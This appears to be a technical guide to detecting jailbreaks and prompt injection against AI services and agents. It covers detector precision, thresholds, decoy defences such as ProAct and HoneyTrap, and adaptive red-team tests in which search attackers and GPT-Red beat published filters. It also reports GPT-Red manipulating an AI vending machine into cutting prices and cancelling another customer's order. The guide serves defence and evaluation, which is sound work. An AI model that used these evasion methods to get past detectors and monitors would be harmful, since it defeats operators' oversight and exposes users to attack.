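When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are adversarial. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 950 of the adversarial prompts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 8.7%. Low precision limits how harshly the operator can reasonably respond to a flag.

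### Precision when attacks are rare

If a share π of traffic is adversarial, and the detector has recall R and false positive rate F, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With recall fixed at 95%, precision varies as follows:

| Adversarial share of traffic | F = 1% | F = 0.1% | F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

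When attacks become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. Operators seldom know what share of their traffic is attacks, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible shares. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up more of the traffic. For an agent, such a point might be a payment or a message to an outsider.

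Published tests tend to understate how often alerts are false because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector tested in the paper scored a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. But with attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised about 12 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

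Rules that judge whole accounts can also produce more false alarms than true ones when attackers are rare. With 100,000 harmless accounts and 50 attackers, a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless accounts gives 100 false alarms and at most 50 true ones. If the operator suspended every flagged account, at least two-thirds of those suspended would be innocent. In the earlier example with novelists and security researchers, 1.9% of harmless accounts reached three flags, which would mean 1,900 false alarms here.

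### Choosing a threshold

Let p be the probability that a prompt with a given score is adversarial. Blocking it is cheaper on average than letting it through if

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

where C_block is the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a missed attack. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a wrong block, the operator should block whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The classifier's score usually differs from p. If the developer trained it on equal numbers of adversarial and harmless prompts, a well-calibrated score is the probability of an attack when half of all traffic is adversarial. To correct the score, the operator converts it to odds and multiplies by the real odds of an attack, here 1 to 999. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become 19 to 999, so p is 1.9%. A score of 0.99 gives 9%, and 0.999 gives 50%. To block prompts when p reaches 4.8%, the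 operator would set the score threshold at about 0.98.

Scores are often poorly calibrated, so comparing measured results at several thresholds is safer. *CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model whose first stage screens requests in about 8 milliseconds. At a threshold of 0.3, this screen caught 88.9% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and flagged 16.2%. In the million-prompt example, lowering the threshold would catch 66 more attacks and flag about 95,000 more harmless prompts. The lower threshold makes sense only if missing an attack does over 1,400 times as much harm as blocking a harmless prompt. The test had just 210 harmless requests, all written to resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

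A threshold may not carry over when the developer retrains the classifier. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times and chose the threshold with the best F1 each time. The chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the detectors performed about equally well at their own thresholds.

The operator also has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that its thresholds came from the same harmless data as its test results, which favours the detectors. A fairer check is to set the threshold on one period's traffic and run the detector silently on the next. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way for a month, starting in December 2025.

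Review capacity may be a stricter limit than these costs. At three minutes each, 10,940 flags a day would take 547 hours to review, or about 68 full-time reviewers. Five reviewers could read 800 a day, so the operator would have to raise the threshold until the detector produced no more than that, or have another model screen the flags first. The account rule's 150 alarms would take only 50 hours even at 20 minutes each, so reviewers' time is probably better spent on accounts than on single prompts.

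### A cheap screen followed by a costlier one

If the first screen only passes prompts to a more accurate classifier, a false alarm leads to extra computation instead of a wrong block. In the million-prompt example, the second classifier would process about 1.1% of traffic, 8.7% of which would be attacks. If it catches 90% of those attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives, it flags 855 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts. Precision rises to about 90%, while recall falls from 95% to 85.5%.

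The 1% is optimistic, because two classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same harmless prompts. If the second classifier flagged 10% of the harmless prompts that the first had flagged, precision would be only 46%. Combining classifiers that make different mistakes therefore helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

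In the two-stage version, the first threshold was set low enough to flag the vast majority of known red-team attacks, and the second was set so that the classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the later production system, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges.

A second stage doesn't always improve much on the first. *CT0* also tested a version that sent inputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower model. This version caught 94.4% of harmful requests and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones, almost the same as the first stage alone at a threshold of 0.2, but it ran the slower model on about 34% of inputs.

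*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design with two thresholds, in which a probe decides the clear cases and a model that needs more compute decides those between the thresholds. Widening the gap between the thresholds reduces misses but uses more compute. In an example from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) with a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends only scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the next stage, while a margin of 0.15 sends everything up to 0.30, which accounts for most of the running time.

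Classifiers can be confidently wrong, and a middle band doesn't catch those errors. One of Shire and Kim's detectors scored 32.1% of a set of harmless, security-related prompts at 0.9 or higher, and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower. Only about 5% fell in between, so a second stage that checked only the middle would have corrected few of the errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns of the opposite error, where a real attack gets a low score and the system treats that score as strong evidence of safety. It seems better to send everything that scores high to the second stage, as Anthropic does, and to rely on the account's history to reveal attacks that scored low.

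### Responses in order of severity

The operator can respond to a flag in several ways:

| Response | What the attacker learns | What a wrongly flagged user suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Nothing about the detector, but it gets the target's answer | Some loss of privacy if people read the log |
| Ask for clarification | That the request looked doubtful, and perhaps which part | An extra question |
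| Send it to a stricter model or a reviewer | Little, unless the answer changes or takes noticeably longer | A delay, or a more cautious answer |
| Slow the account down | That the operator suspects the account, once the delay is obvious | Waiting, which can break an automated job |
| Block the prompt | That this variant failed | No answer, and often no explanation |
| Suspend the account | That something about the account gave it away | Loss of the service, and possibly of stored work |

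The cost formula applies to each response separately, with C_block replaced by the harm from using that response wrongly. If an unnecessary clarifying question does a hundredth as much harm as a missed attack, asking is worthwhile when p is above about 1%. If wrongly suspending a customer does nine times as much harm as leaving an attacker active, suspension is justified only when p is above 90%, and a single flag rarely puts p that high.

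**Asking for clarification** is useful when the right response depends on the user's purpose, as with a question about how a poison works. An honest user can usually explain their purpose in a sentence, but an attacker model can easily generate a false one. The operator should score the explanation along with the request and not accept it as proof of good intent.

A stricter model can still answer the harmless part of a flagged request, and if the system is an agent, the stricter model might run without access to tools. A human reviewer takes minutes or hours, so review before an action is taken suits actions that can wait, such as a large payment.

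**Slowing down** an account works only if the limit covers all its requests combined. PAIR runs 30 conversations in parallel, with up to three attempts in each, so a 30-second delay on every reply would add only 90 seconds to a full search. A limit of one request a minute across the account would make the search take an hour and a half. Neither would do much against an attacker that has many accounts or needs only a few prompts.

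Blocking a prompt at the screen can be worse for an honest user than letting the target refuse it. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a mistaken refusal by rephrasing, whereas a blocked prompt never reaches the target. The message shown to a blocked user should at least explain that an automatic check stopped the request and how to appeal, even if it doesn't reveal what triggered the check.

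Suspending an account hurts an honest customer more than an attacker, who may need only minutes to open another. A person should review the evidence first, and a temporary restriction is often enough during the review. If the flag concerns a prompt injection, the operator should remove the planted content and warn the user instead of suspending the account.

### Replies that mislead the attacker

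An operator could respond to a flag with a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, rather than with a refusal. If the attacker's judge scores the reply as a success, the search can end.

#### ProAct

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built a defence called ProAct around this idea. It has three steps, each carried out by a language model:

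1. A refusal judge checks whether the target has refused a request. If so, it passes on a short summary of the topic.
2. A defender writes a decoy, a harmless reply that seems to comply. Often this is meaningless encoded text that claims to contain the instructions. The defender sees only the summary, which lowers the risk that it produces something harmful.
3. An evaluator judges whether the decoy looks harmful and relevant. If not, the defender revises it until the evaluator is convinced or the attempts run out.

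A separate input or output filter can also trigger the decoy.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six targets and four sets of harmful requests. Three of the attacks (PAIR, TAP and DAGR) search for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming builds up a conversation. The table shows attack success on 100 requests from one set, JailbreakBench, without and with ProAct:

| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
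|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| TAP | 68% → 9% | 2% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| DAGR | 88% → 33% | 38% → 6% | 78% → 14% |
| X-Teaming | 94% → 28% | 37% → 18% | 79% → 69% |

ProAct works very well against PAIR and TAP, but much less reliably against X-Teaming. One likely reason is that ProAct acts only after a refusal, and a conversation that moves gradually towards its goal may provoke few refusals. On GPT-4.1-mini, adding an output filter reduced X-Teaming's success rate to at most 2% of requests in any set, but DAGR still succeeded on 30% to 41%.

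The researchers argue that ordinary refusals help attackers improve. Among PAIR attacks that eventually beat an input filter, 12% succeeded at the first step, 36% by the third and all of them by the fifth. The last figure had to be 100% because the sample included only successful attacks. The cumulative success rate would also rise if the attacker kept trying without learning anything, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of refusals.

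ProAct added an average of 374 input tokens and about 3 output tokens on ordinary requests, compared with 1,476 and 814 on attacks. Scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, didn't change. But IFEval contains ordinary tasks that a target has little reason to refuse, so it doesn't measure the effect on users whom the target refuses by mistake.

#### HoneyTrap

Unlike ProAct, which tries to end the attack, *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents to prolong it. One delays its replies and keeps them vague. Another writes long, technical-sounding answers that suggest progress but give nothing useful. A third records the attack, and a fourth adjusts the other agents' replies as the conversation develops. The system is supposed to respond normally to requests that look harmless.

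The main test used 100 prepared attack conversations of three to ten turns, covering seven strategies, such as role play and gradual changes of topic. An attack succeeded if a judge rated any reply as harmful. For each target, the table compares HoneyTrap with the best of four other defences, all of which change the prompt or the system's instructions. The last column gives the share of conversations in which HoneyTrap produced at least one misleading reply.

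| Target | Attack success, best other defence | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Attacks misled by HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 67% |

These are old targets, and the prepared conversations are a poor substitute for an attacker model that reads each reply. The researchers also ran a test they call adaptive, but it used single, carefully engineered prompts, so it doesn't show how HoneyTrap handles such an attacker either. HoneyTrap might do better or worse against an attacker like PAIR than it did in these tests.

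The claim that HoneyTrap exhausts attackers is less convincing. On GPT-3.5-turbo, it made them use 39% to 62% more tokens than the other defences did, though the paper also reports that attackers use 19.8 times the resources of "baseline scenarios". PAIR costs under three cents per successful attack on Vicuna. Raising that by 62% would keep it under five cents, and multiplying it by 19.8 would keep it under 60 cents. HoneyTrap also adds delay on the operator's side, since each agent call takes about 300 milliseconds and an interaction takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds.

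Li and colleagues ran 100 harmless conversations to test HoneyTrap's effect on ordinary users, and the responses received average quality scores between 7.1 and 8.4. They report no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so the claim that quality didn't fall is hard to check. Most of the conversations also came from a standard set of writing, maths and coding tasks, which would rarely look suspicious.

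In one of the HoneyTrap paper's own examples, the system's estimate of malicious intent rises from 0.09 to 0.34 and then 0.55 as a conversation moves from political accountability to leaders whose impairments affected their decisions. The three turns contain no request for harmful content, so a history student could have the same conversation and start to receive deliberately useless answers.

### When decoys fail

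Decoys work only as long as the attacker relies on its judge's scores. In one test, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini gave 100 ProAct decoys an average of 4.80 out of 5 for compliance, and one based on GPT-5 gave them 4.52, so a more capable judge is not enough to expose them. An attacker that checks answers independently would probably do better, for example by asking someone who knows the subject to read them, or by decoding any encoded text, which would reveal whether it is meaningless.

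An attacker can also keep going after its first apparent success. On one set of requests, a decoy made the attacker stop early in an average of 69% of ProAct's successful defences. An attacker that always used all its attempts and then chose the best answer would lose some time to decoys but would still get its later attempts.

Decoys can still work against an attacker that knows they may be present, if checking them takes a lot of effort. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested fake vulnerabilities planted in software to distract agents that search for real ones. An agent warned that the code might contain decoys still spent about 30% of its output on them, and it confirmed 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities than an agent given the same warning but no decoys. A false code word might work similarly if the attacker could test it only by trying it somewhere else. In prompt injection,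 however, the attacker can often see whether the agent carried out the planted task, so a misleading reply wouldn't fool the attacker.

The more serious objection is that decoys deceive honest users. If the operator in the million-prompt example sent one for every flag, 9,990 of the 10,940 decoys each day would go to people who had done nothing wrong. ProAct sends decoys only after the target refuses, so the number reaching honest users would depend on how often the target refuses harmless requests. If the target wrongly refused to tell someone which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, that person could get a confident reply with false or unreadable content, whereas after a plain refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

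An operator should send decoy answers only after a person has reviewed the account and found strong evidence of an attack. By then, the operator could usually suspend the account instead. Decoys are still worth considering if the operator wants to study the attacker or expects it to return under a new name. They should never contain advice that could hurt someone who believed it.

### What to record

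A user who appeals needs a reviewer who can reconstruct the decision, possibly weeks later and after the detector has changed. For each flag that led to action, the operator should keep:

- the original prompt, any decoded version, and enough of the surrounding conversation to show its purpose, including prompts that the detector didn't flag
- the score from each stage, with the threshold and the versions of the detector and policy in use at the time
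- the reply that the user received, marked clearly if it was a decoy
- links to related prompts or accounts, with the reason for each link
- the reviewer's decision and reasons, and the result of any appeal.

HoneyTrap's recording agent also records the suspected strategy, the stage of the attack and its apparent goal, first for each turn and then for the whole session. This could save an investigator a lot of reading, but these entries are a model's guesses. The operator should store them separately from the facts, so that a reviewer can judge the conversation before seeing them. The operator should also keep records at least until the user's deadline to appeal has passed.

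The same records can help retrain the classifier once a person has confirmed the labels. In the million-prompt example, more than nine in ten labels would be wrong if the operator labelled every flagged prompt as an attack. Successful appeals are a good source of harmless prompts that look like attacks, but they reveal only some of the false positives, because many wrongly blocked users will leave without appealing.

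Missed attacks are much harder to find in the log. In the example, the 989,060 unflagged prompts include 50 attacks, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of these prompts at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding any. The operator has to measure recall by sending its own attacks through the detector and counting how many it flags.

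## Testing the detector against an attacker that adapts to it

A detector's measured recall depends heavily on which attacks the operator tests it with. The easiest source is a public collection of old jailbreaks and injections. Such a collection usually makes a detector look better than it is, because the people and models that wrote the prompts had no chance to adapt them to that detector. The developer may also have trained the detector on the same prompts or similar ones.

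### Static, transferred and adaptive tests

Tests differ in what the attacker may query while it prepares its prompts:

| Test | What the attacker may query | What a low success rate means |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing, because the prompts already exist | The system stops these known attacks |
| Transferred | A copy of the system, or a similar one | Attacks prepared elsewhere seldom work here |
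| Adaptive | The system under test, including its detector, up to a set budget | This attacker seldom found a way through within its budget |

Researchers use "adaptive" in different ways. Aremu and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if it used verdicts or scores from any version of the detector, including a copy on its own machine. By this definition, an attacker that revises its prompts only in response to the target's refusals is not adaptive, however many queries it makes. A developer can therefore run PAIR against a target without the detector, pass the resulting prompts through the detector afterward, and report a test that sounds demanding even though the attacker never responded to the detector.

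A transferred test can be as hard as an adaptive one if the operator uses a public classifier unchanged. If the operator has fine-tuned the classifier privately, a sensible transferred test would let the attacker practise on the public version first.

Adaptive tests also vary in what the attacker sees after each attempt. It may see only the reply a customer would get, or also the detector's verdict, or even the detector's exact score. The score helps most, because the attacker can use it to judge whether a failed prompt came close to evading the detector.

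### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three change the prompt, three retrain the target model, four filter its inputs or outputs, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. The attackers were a gradient-based optimiser, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a model rewrites earlier attempts, and more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

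For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. MetaSecAlign, a target model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but the search attacker reached 96%. Data Sentinel, a detector originally reported to miss almost no attacks, failed in every case.

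The filters are the closest to an input screen. Three are small classifiers, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a Google product. The table shows results with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the target. The attack figures come from a subset of at most 80 AgentDojo cases, while the share of ordinary tasks completed covers the whole benchmark. The "old attack" is a single template that comes with the benchmark. Nasr and colleagues ran it, so that column shows their measurements rather than the filter developers' claims.

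| Filter | Old attack succeeds | Search attacker succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The search attacker beat PIGuard in most cases, although PIGuard looks perfect against the old attack. In this test, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a filter, even though PIGuard had flagged under 1% of harmless inputs in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. A few wrong flags on tool results can probably spoil many tasks.

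The old attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so a static test on that target would have given a perfect score to every filter, even one that blocked nothing. The search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases without a filter, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard.

These tests favored the attacker in some ways. It received the filter's verdict and confidence score, and could make up to 800 queries without losing its account. On Gemini, the filters raised the median number of queries per success from 13 to between 21 and 46. A stateful detector could have used the extra failures as evidence, but Nasr and colleagues didn't test one.

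Hiding the design of MELON, the second defence that relies on hidden information, helped only a little. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing the design and in 95% when it knew it. When testing a detector, an operator should give the attacker a description of it, since a design can leak and is hard to change afterwards.

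Even a strong automated attacker can miss weaknesses. The search attacker succeeded on 69% of 29 combinations of task, target and defence, while at least one person succeeded on each. The comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

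### PIShield under adaptive attack

Zou and colleagues report a much better result from their own test of PIShield, their linear classifier that reads a model's activations. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and the models, and it optimised each injection so that PIShield would classify it as harmless and the target would follow it. On four sets of 100 examples, PIShield missed 2% of injections in one set and none in the others. The researchers suggest that an injection becomes easier to detect as it gets better at redirecting the target, so the attacker's two aims conflict.

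This is plausible, because PIShield checks for signs that a text works as an instruction. However, the figures don't show that optimised injections were easier to detect. PIShield missed at most 1% of ordinary injections in the same four sets, so its miss rate could hardly fall further.

The attacker may also have been weak. Zou and colleagues used one gradient-based optimiser, and Nasr and colleagues consider such optimisers unreliable against language models. The results give only PIShield's miss rate, so it's unclear how many of the optimised injections would have redirected the target. A test by outsiders, using a trained attacker model or skilled people, would be much stronger evidence.

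### Attacker models as test instruments

An attacker model is useful for testing because the operator can rerun it after every change to the detector. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter attacker for each combination of target and defence. The defences they tested were ways of training the target itself, but an operator could use the same approach on a target protected by a detector.

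Two defences were compared. Activation training teaches the target to have the same activations just before it answers, whether or not the prompt contains an injection. Output training teaches it to give the same answer in both cases. The attacker wrote eight injections for each of 108 cases it had not trained on, and an injection counted as a success if the target's reply began with a particular word. A harmless goal like this suits routine testing, because a simple rule can score it and nobody has to generate dangerous text.

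| Target | Defence | Old attacks, average success per attempt | Trained attacker, at least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 64.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Activation training | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output training | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 80.3% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activation training | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Output training | 27.6% | 57.4% |

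The last two columns count success differently, but this explains little of the increase on Qwen3-8B. Eight independent attempts at 0.7% each would produce at least one success in 5.5% of cases (1 − 0.993^8), compared with the measured 59.3%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the two defences ranked in the opposite order under the old attacks.

The result for activation training on GPT-OSS-20B looks suspicious. With eight attempts, the trained attacker did slightly worse than the old attacks on average with one attempt. It probably never came close to finding the best attacks on that target, so 37.0% is likely an underestimate. A tester should run the old attacks alongside the trained attacker and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

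For jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter attackers and allowed them up to 40 attempts per request. Activation training worked much better here than against injections, cutting attack success from 88–100% to 0–33%, depending on the target. A defence that works against jailbreaks may be weak against injections, so an operator exposed to both should test the defence against each type of attack.

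#### GPT-Red

OpenAI uses an attacker model, GPT-Red, to test and harden its models. It trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of target models learn at the same time, so each has to adapt as the other improves. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026.

GPT-Red may not be small. OpenAI's announcement gives no parameter count, and the company says it trained GPT-Red with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs used. GPT-Red's success is therefore poor evidence of what a small attacker model could do.

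OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an internal recreation of a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Nasr and colleagues found that humans did better than the automated attacker, but they used a different attacker, and such comparisons also depend on how much time and information each side gets.

The company also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. That rate is per attempt, so if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 5% of the time. More importantly, GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so the figure mostly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. The small attacker in *Climbing the Hill*, which had never trained against Sol, succeeded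 on 2.9% of first attempts, but the two rates are not directly comparable because it planted its injections in content that an agent reads.

One of OpenAI's experiments shows why transferred tests matter. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item, getting a new item ordered and offered for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. None of the practice attempts would have reached a detector on the real machine.

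OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so other operators need their own attacker. They can start with the models Limbach and colleagues released and train them further against their own system.

### Running the test

A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the attacker's goals, what counts as success, and the budget of queries and accounts.
2. Set the detector's threshold on ordinary traffic, and don't change it during the test.
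3. Choose attackers from several families, including at least one that nobody has used to train or tune the detector.
4. Run each attacker with the detector off, to confirm that it can beat the target.
5. Turn on the whole system and run each attacker again from the start, so that it can adapt to the detector.
6. Send harmless traffic through the same system to measure false positives and delay.
7. Have people check the claimed successes and a sample of the failures.

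The first step should also limit what the attacker can change, because otherwise it can win a test in ways no outsider could use. The *GPT-Red* paper describes a rule that lets the attacker edit one tool response or a few unprotected files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

Testing the whole system can reveal failures that a test of the classifier alone would miss. Shah and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an 8-billion-parameter model as the reviewer. The reviewer flagged between 21% and 32% of attacks, depending on the benchmark. It was then supposed to quote the injection so that the software could delete it, but the quotation matched the original text in under 1% of flagged cases. The software therefore passed almost every flagged attack to the target unchanged. PromptArmor's developers report better results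 with more capable reviewers.

The whole system also includes account histories, request limits and suspensions. These may stop an attacker that the classifier alone would not, so the test should include them and let the attacker switch accounts within its budget.

#### What to report

Suppose an operator runs an attacker on 100 goals with up to 50 attempts each, and suspends the attacker's access at the first account-level alarm. The results might look like this:

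| Attempts allowed | Success with detector off | Success with detector on | Stopped before any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 12% | 85% |

In this invented example, three-quarters of the attacker's successes with the detector on come within the first ten attempts, which a single success rate at 50 attempts would not show. A better prompt classifier would therefore help more than a longer account history.

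The operator should also report how many attempts the attacker makes before detection, and include the runs in which the detector caught the attacker too late or not at all. If the operator averaged only the 85 runs that it stopped in time, the detector would look faster than it is.

The success rate per submission can mislead when attackers keep submitting after they succeed. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini-2.5 Flash succeeded without the Prompt Guard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The rate was probably higher with the filter because the competition rewarded short prompts, so people who had found a working prompt kept submitting shorter versions. The filter itself is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Measuring the share of goals that an attacker reaches within a fixed budget avoids this problem.

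Comparisons between detectors are fair only if the detectors have the same false positive rate, both per prompt and per account. For an agent, the operator should also report the share of ordinary tasks completed. The delay for the slowest 1% of harmless requests is more informative than the average delay, because a second-stage check may slow down only a few requests.

### What zero successes prove

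Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the operator sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The true rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other test sizes, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer:

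| Independent attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% per attempt still allows an attacker up to about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To show that this chance is below 5%, the operator would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the last and some goals are easier than others. It's better to count a whole run at one goal as a single trial, so 30 failed runs of ten attempts each count as 30 trials, not 300. The operator can then be 95% confident that the attacker would reach at most 9.5% of similar goals within ten attempts. With 300 failed runs, that limit would be about 1%. The goals should be a random sample of those the operator cares about, because testing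 only unusually hard ones would make the limit too low.

The limit also applies only to the attacker in the test. The untrained attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in none of 560 cases against GPT-5.6-Terra, which would put its success rate below about 0.5%, but training raised the rate to 45.0%. More attempts by the untrained attacker would have lowered the limit without providing any information about the trained one.

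### Signs of a bad test

Several signs suggest that a reported result is too good:

- The attacker also fails when the detector is off, or does worse than a set of old prompts.
- The attacker never receives any response from the detector, but the developer calls the test adaptive.
- The budget is much smaller than a real attacker could afford, or the attacker gets only one run per goal.
- The test counts the target's refusals as detections.
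- The attacks come from the same family as the detector's training data.
- The developer chose the threshold after seeing the test results, or doesn't report false positives.
- The defended system does little useful work. Output training reduced attack success on one of Shah and colleagues' targets, Phi-4-reasoning, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 69.6% to 6.7%.
- Nobody checked the judge against human labels.

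A lenient judge can bias a test in either direction. If it scores the final results, it counts failed attacks as successes and makes the detector look worse than it is. If it guides the attacker, the attacker may stop after a false success or learn to exploit the judge's errors, which makes the detector look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their attackers raise its score without achieving anything meaningful, so they checked successful attacks by hand. The judge that guides the attacker should therefore not also score the final results.

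Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 responses. A dedicated classifier detected 97.4% of real jailbreak successes, but only 83.5% of the successes it reported were real. On a similar mix of responses, it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17). General chat models used as judges undercounted successes.

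A judge that agreed well with people in one study may fail in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that judges often did little better than chance once the targets, attacks and kinds of request changed. Attackers can also target judges directly. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, a security company's research lab, reports a 99% success rate in manipulating models used as reviewers and claims that retraining can bring this near zero.

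The operator should therefore check the judge on responses from its own test. If people read 100 randomly chosen "successes" and reject 20, about a fifth of the reported successes are probably false. People also need to read some of the reported failures, because a judge that misses real successes would make the detector look safer than it is.
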